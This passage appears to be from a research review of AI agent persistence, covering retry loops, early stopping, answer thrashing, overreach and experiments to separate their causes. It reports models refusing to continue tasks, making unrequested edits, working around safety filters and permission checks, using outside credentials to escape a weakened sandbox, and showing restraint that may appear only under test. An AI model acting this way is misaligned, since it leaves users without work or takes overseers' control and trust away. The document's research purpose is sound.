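Larger collections of logs can show how persistence relates to success, which single transcripts can't. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 computational biology research projects, with up to 24 hours for each. They scored each run by how many of its results closely matched those of a published study. Another language model then read a shortened log of each of the 260 runs and classified its failures using a list of ten types.

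Repetitive retry loops were about 2.2 times as frequent in the lowest-scoring group of runs as across all runs, and none of the 65 highest-scoring runs contained one. If the lowest-scoring group, like the highest-scoring one, made up a quarter of the runs, it contained about 55% of the loops. Runs in the lowest-scoring group also stopped too early 2.0 times as often as runs overall.

The loops may have lowered the scores by wasting time. But a missing program or an unmanageably large file could cause both a loop and a low score, and software setup problems were also more common in the lowest-scoring runs. The comparison also mixes strong and weak models, and the model that labelled the failures received each run's scores, which may have influenced its labels. Comparing runs by the same model on the same project, with the scores hidden from the labelling model, would give clearer evidence.

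*SimulCost* (Cao, Lai et al., 2026) studied a simpler decision about when to stop. Five older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose settings for physics simulations. A finer grid, for example, makes a simulation more accurate but requires more computation. In one version, the models had up to ten trials. After each trial, they received the error, the total computation used so far and whether the result had converged, meaning it was accurate enough for the task.

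Experts who read the logs found that models sometimes reached convergence early but kept searching for a better setting, even though the instructions said that every trial added to the cost. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the number of grid cells, and trials with 100 and 200 cells cost 1 and 4 units. If the second trial converges, the total cost is 5 units. A further trial with 150 cells might find a lower-cost setting but would raise the total to 7.25 units. To minimise the total, a model should therefore stop as soon as it has a valid result.

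This looks like persistence that lowers the agent's return, but the instructions may have encouraged it. The prompt in the published example includes instructions to minimise the total cost and to find the "optimal parameter", and the second could be a reason to continue after finding an adequate one. The models also made the opposite mistake of stopping too early. In one case, a model accepted a result that seemed perfect only because the simulation had stopped after a single step.

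On average, trial and error by most of the models used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computation as a simple scan through the possible settings. That figure includes computation spent on unnecessarily fine grids, so it doesn't measure persistence alone. Cao and colleagues recommend letting the model run a scanning program instead of choosing each trial itself. Asking GPT-5 to reason more or less before answering made no significant overall difference.

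Long persistence can also serve a clear purpose. In August 2026, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on AI agents that had spent days trying to learn how they were scored.

### Giving up, changing answers and overreach

Mythos Preview, which made 847 attempts with a broken tool, also gave up too easily at times. Several Anthropic employees reported that it had declared a task too difficult and refused to continue, even after several further exchanges. Anthropic's automated monitoring of expressed emotion missed these cases. Opus 4.6 sometimes avoided tedious work such as counting many items by hand. A single general tendency to persist would not explain this mix of behavior.

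Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, measures this more systematically. During the later stages of training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and estimated how often the model committed to an answer and then changed its mind at least ten times. Mythos 5.1 did this less often than any other model measured. Responses with such sustained uncertainty were three to five times as likely to express distress.

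Only about 1% of the model's expressed distress came from broken or impossible tasks. The rest came from tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to check. The broken tool and the unprovable inequality are therefore unusual examples of distress, at least for this newer model.

Persistence can also take the form of overreach, where a model does more than the user asked for or allowed. Users of Fable 5.1 can set how much effort it puts into a task. It scored highest at medium effort on FrontierCode, a test of 150 programming tasks that counts any edit outside a task's scope as a failure. At higher effort, it met more of the requirements for correct code but also made more small edits that nobody had requested. Telling it to be brief reduced these edits.

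In a more serious form of overreach, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

A newer test measures what models do when they run out of permitted methods. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used passwords, keys or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

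This is a large improvement, but some of the restraint may appear only in tests. Mythos 5.2 and its publicly available version, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

### Separating the possible causes

None of these cases comes from an experiment that varied only the randomness of the model's training rewards. Developers also publish little about those rewards, so outsiders can't check whether the models that persist most were trained with the most variable rewards.

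Other explanations are at least as plausible. A prompt may demand an answer without allowing the model to report failure. Training on tasks that take many hours may reward models for not giving up. A tool that returns nothing also gives less reason to stop than one that reports a permanent fault. An experimenter could separate these causes by training several copies of one model and then giving each copy a tool that works at first and later stops:

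| Possible cause | What to change | Result if the cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's silence | Have the broken tool return a clear error message | Fewer attempts with the message |
| The instructions | Tell the model that it may stop and report the problem | Fewer attempts with permission to stop |
| Training on long tasks | Train some copies only on short tasks | Fewer attempts by those copies |
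| Random reward | Train some copies with random rewards and others with steady rewards of the same average size | More attempts by the copies with random rewards |

The first two comparisons need no new training. For the last one, the experimenter could give one group a reward of 0.5 for every right answer, and the other a reward of 1 for a random half of its right answers. Wrong answers would get no reward in either group.

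The usual GRPO algorithm would spoil this comparison because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. If half the answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.25 with steady rewards and 0.43 with random ones. Training would then push the steady group towards right answers about 1.7 times as strongly as the random group. The experimenter should therefore switch off this division and check that both groups have learned the task equally well before the tool stops working.

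Unreliable tools during training might matter more than random grades for answers. When a model's commands often fail and then work on a later try, the model receives something close to partial reinforcement for retrying. An experiment could isolate the effect of randomness by training one group of models with a tool that fails on every second call and another with a tool that fails on a random half of calls.

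Answer thrashing needs its own experiment. The experimenter could mislabel some problems every time and others at random half the time. If the correct answer is 24, a label that switches randomly between 24 and 48 rewards both answers equally on average, so it should create less of a fixed habit than a label that is always 48. If thrashing is more common on the problems that are always mislabeled, the cause is the wrong label rather than randomness.

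Thrashing is so rare that such a test must focus on the relabelled problems. With ordinary training transcripts, an experimenter would need about 235,000 per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the thrashing rate from 0.01% to 0.02%.
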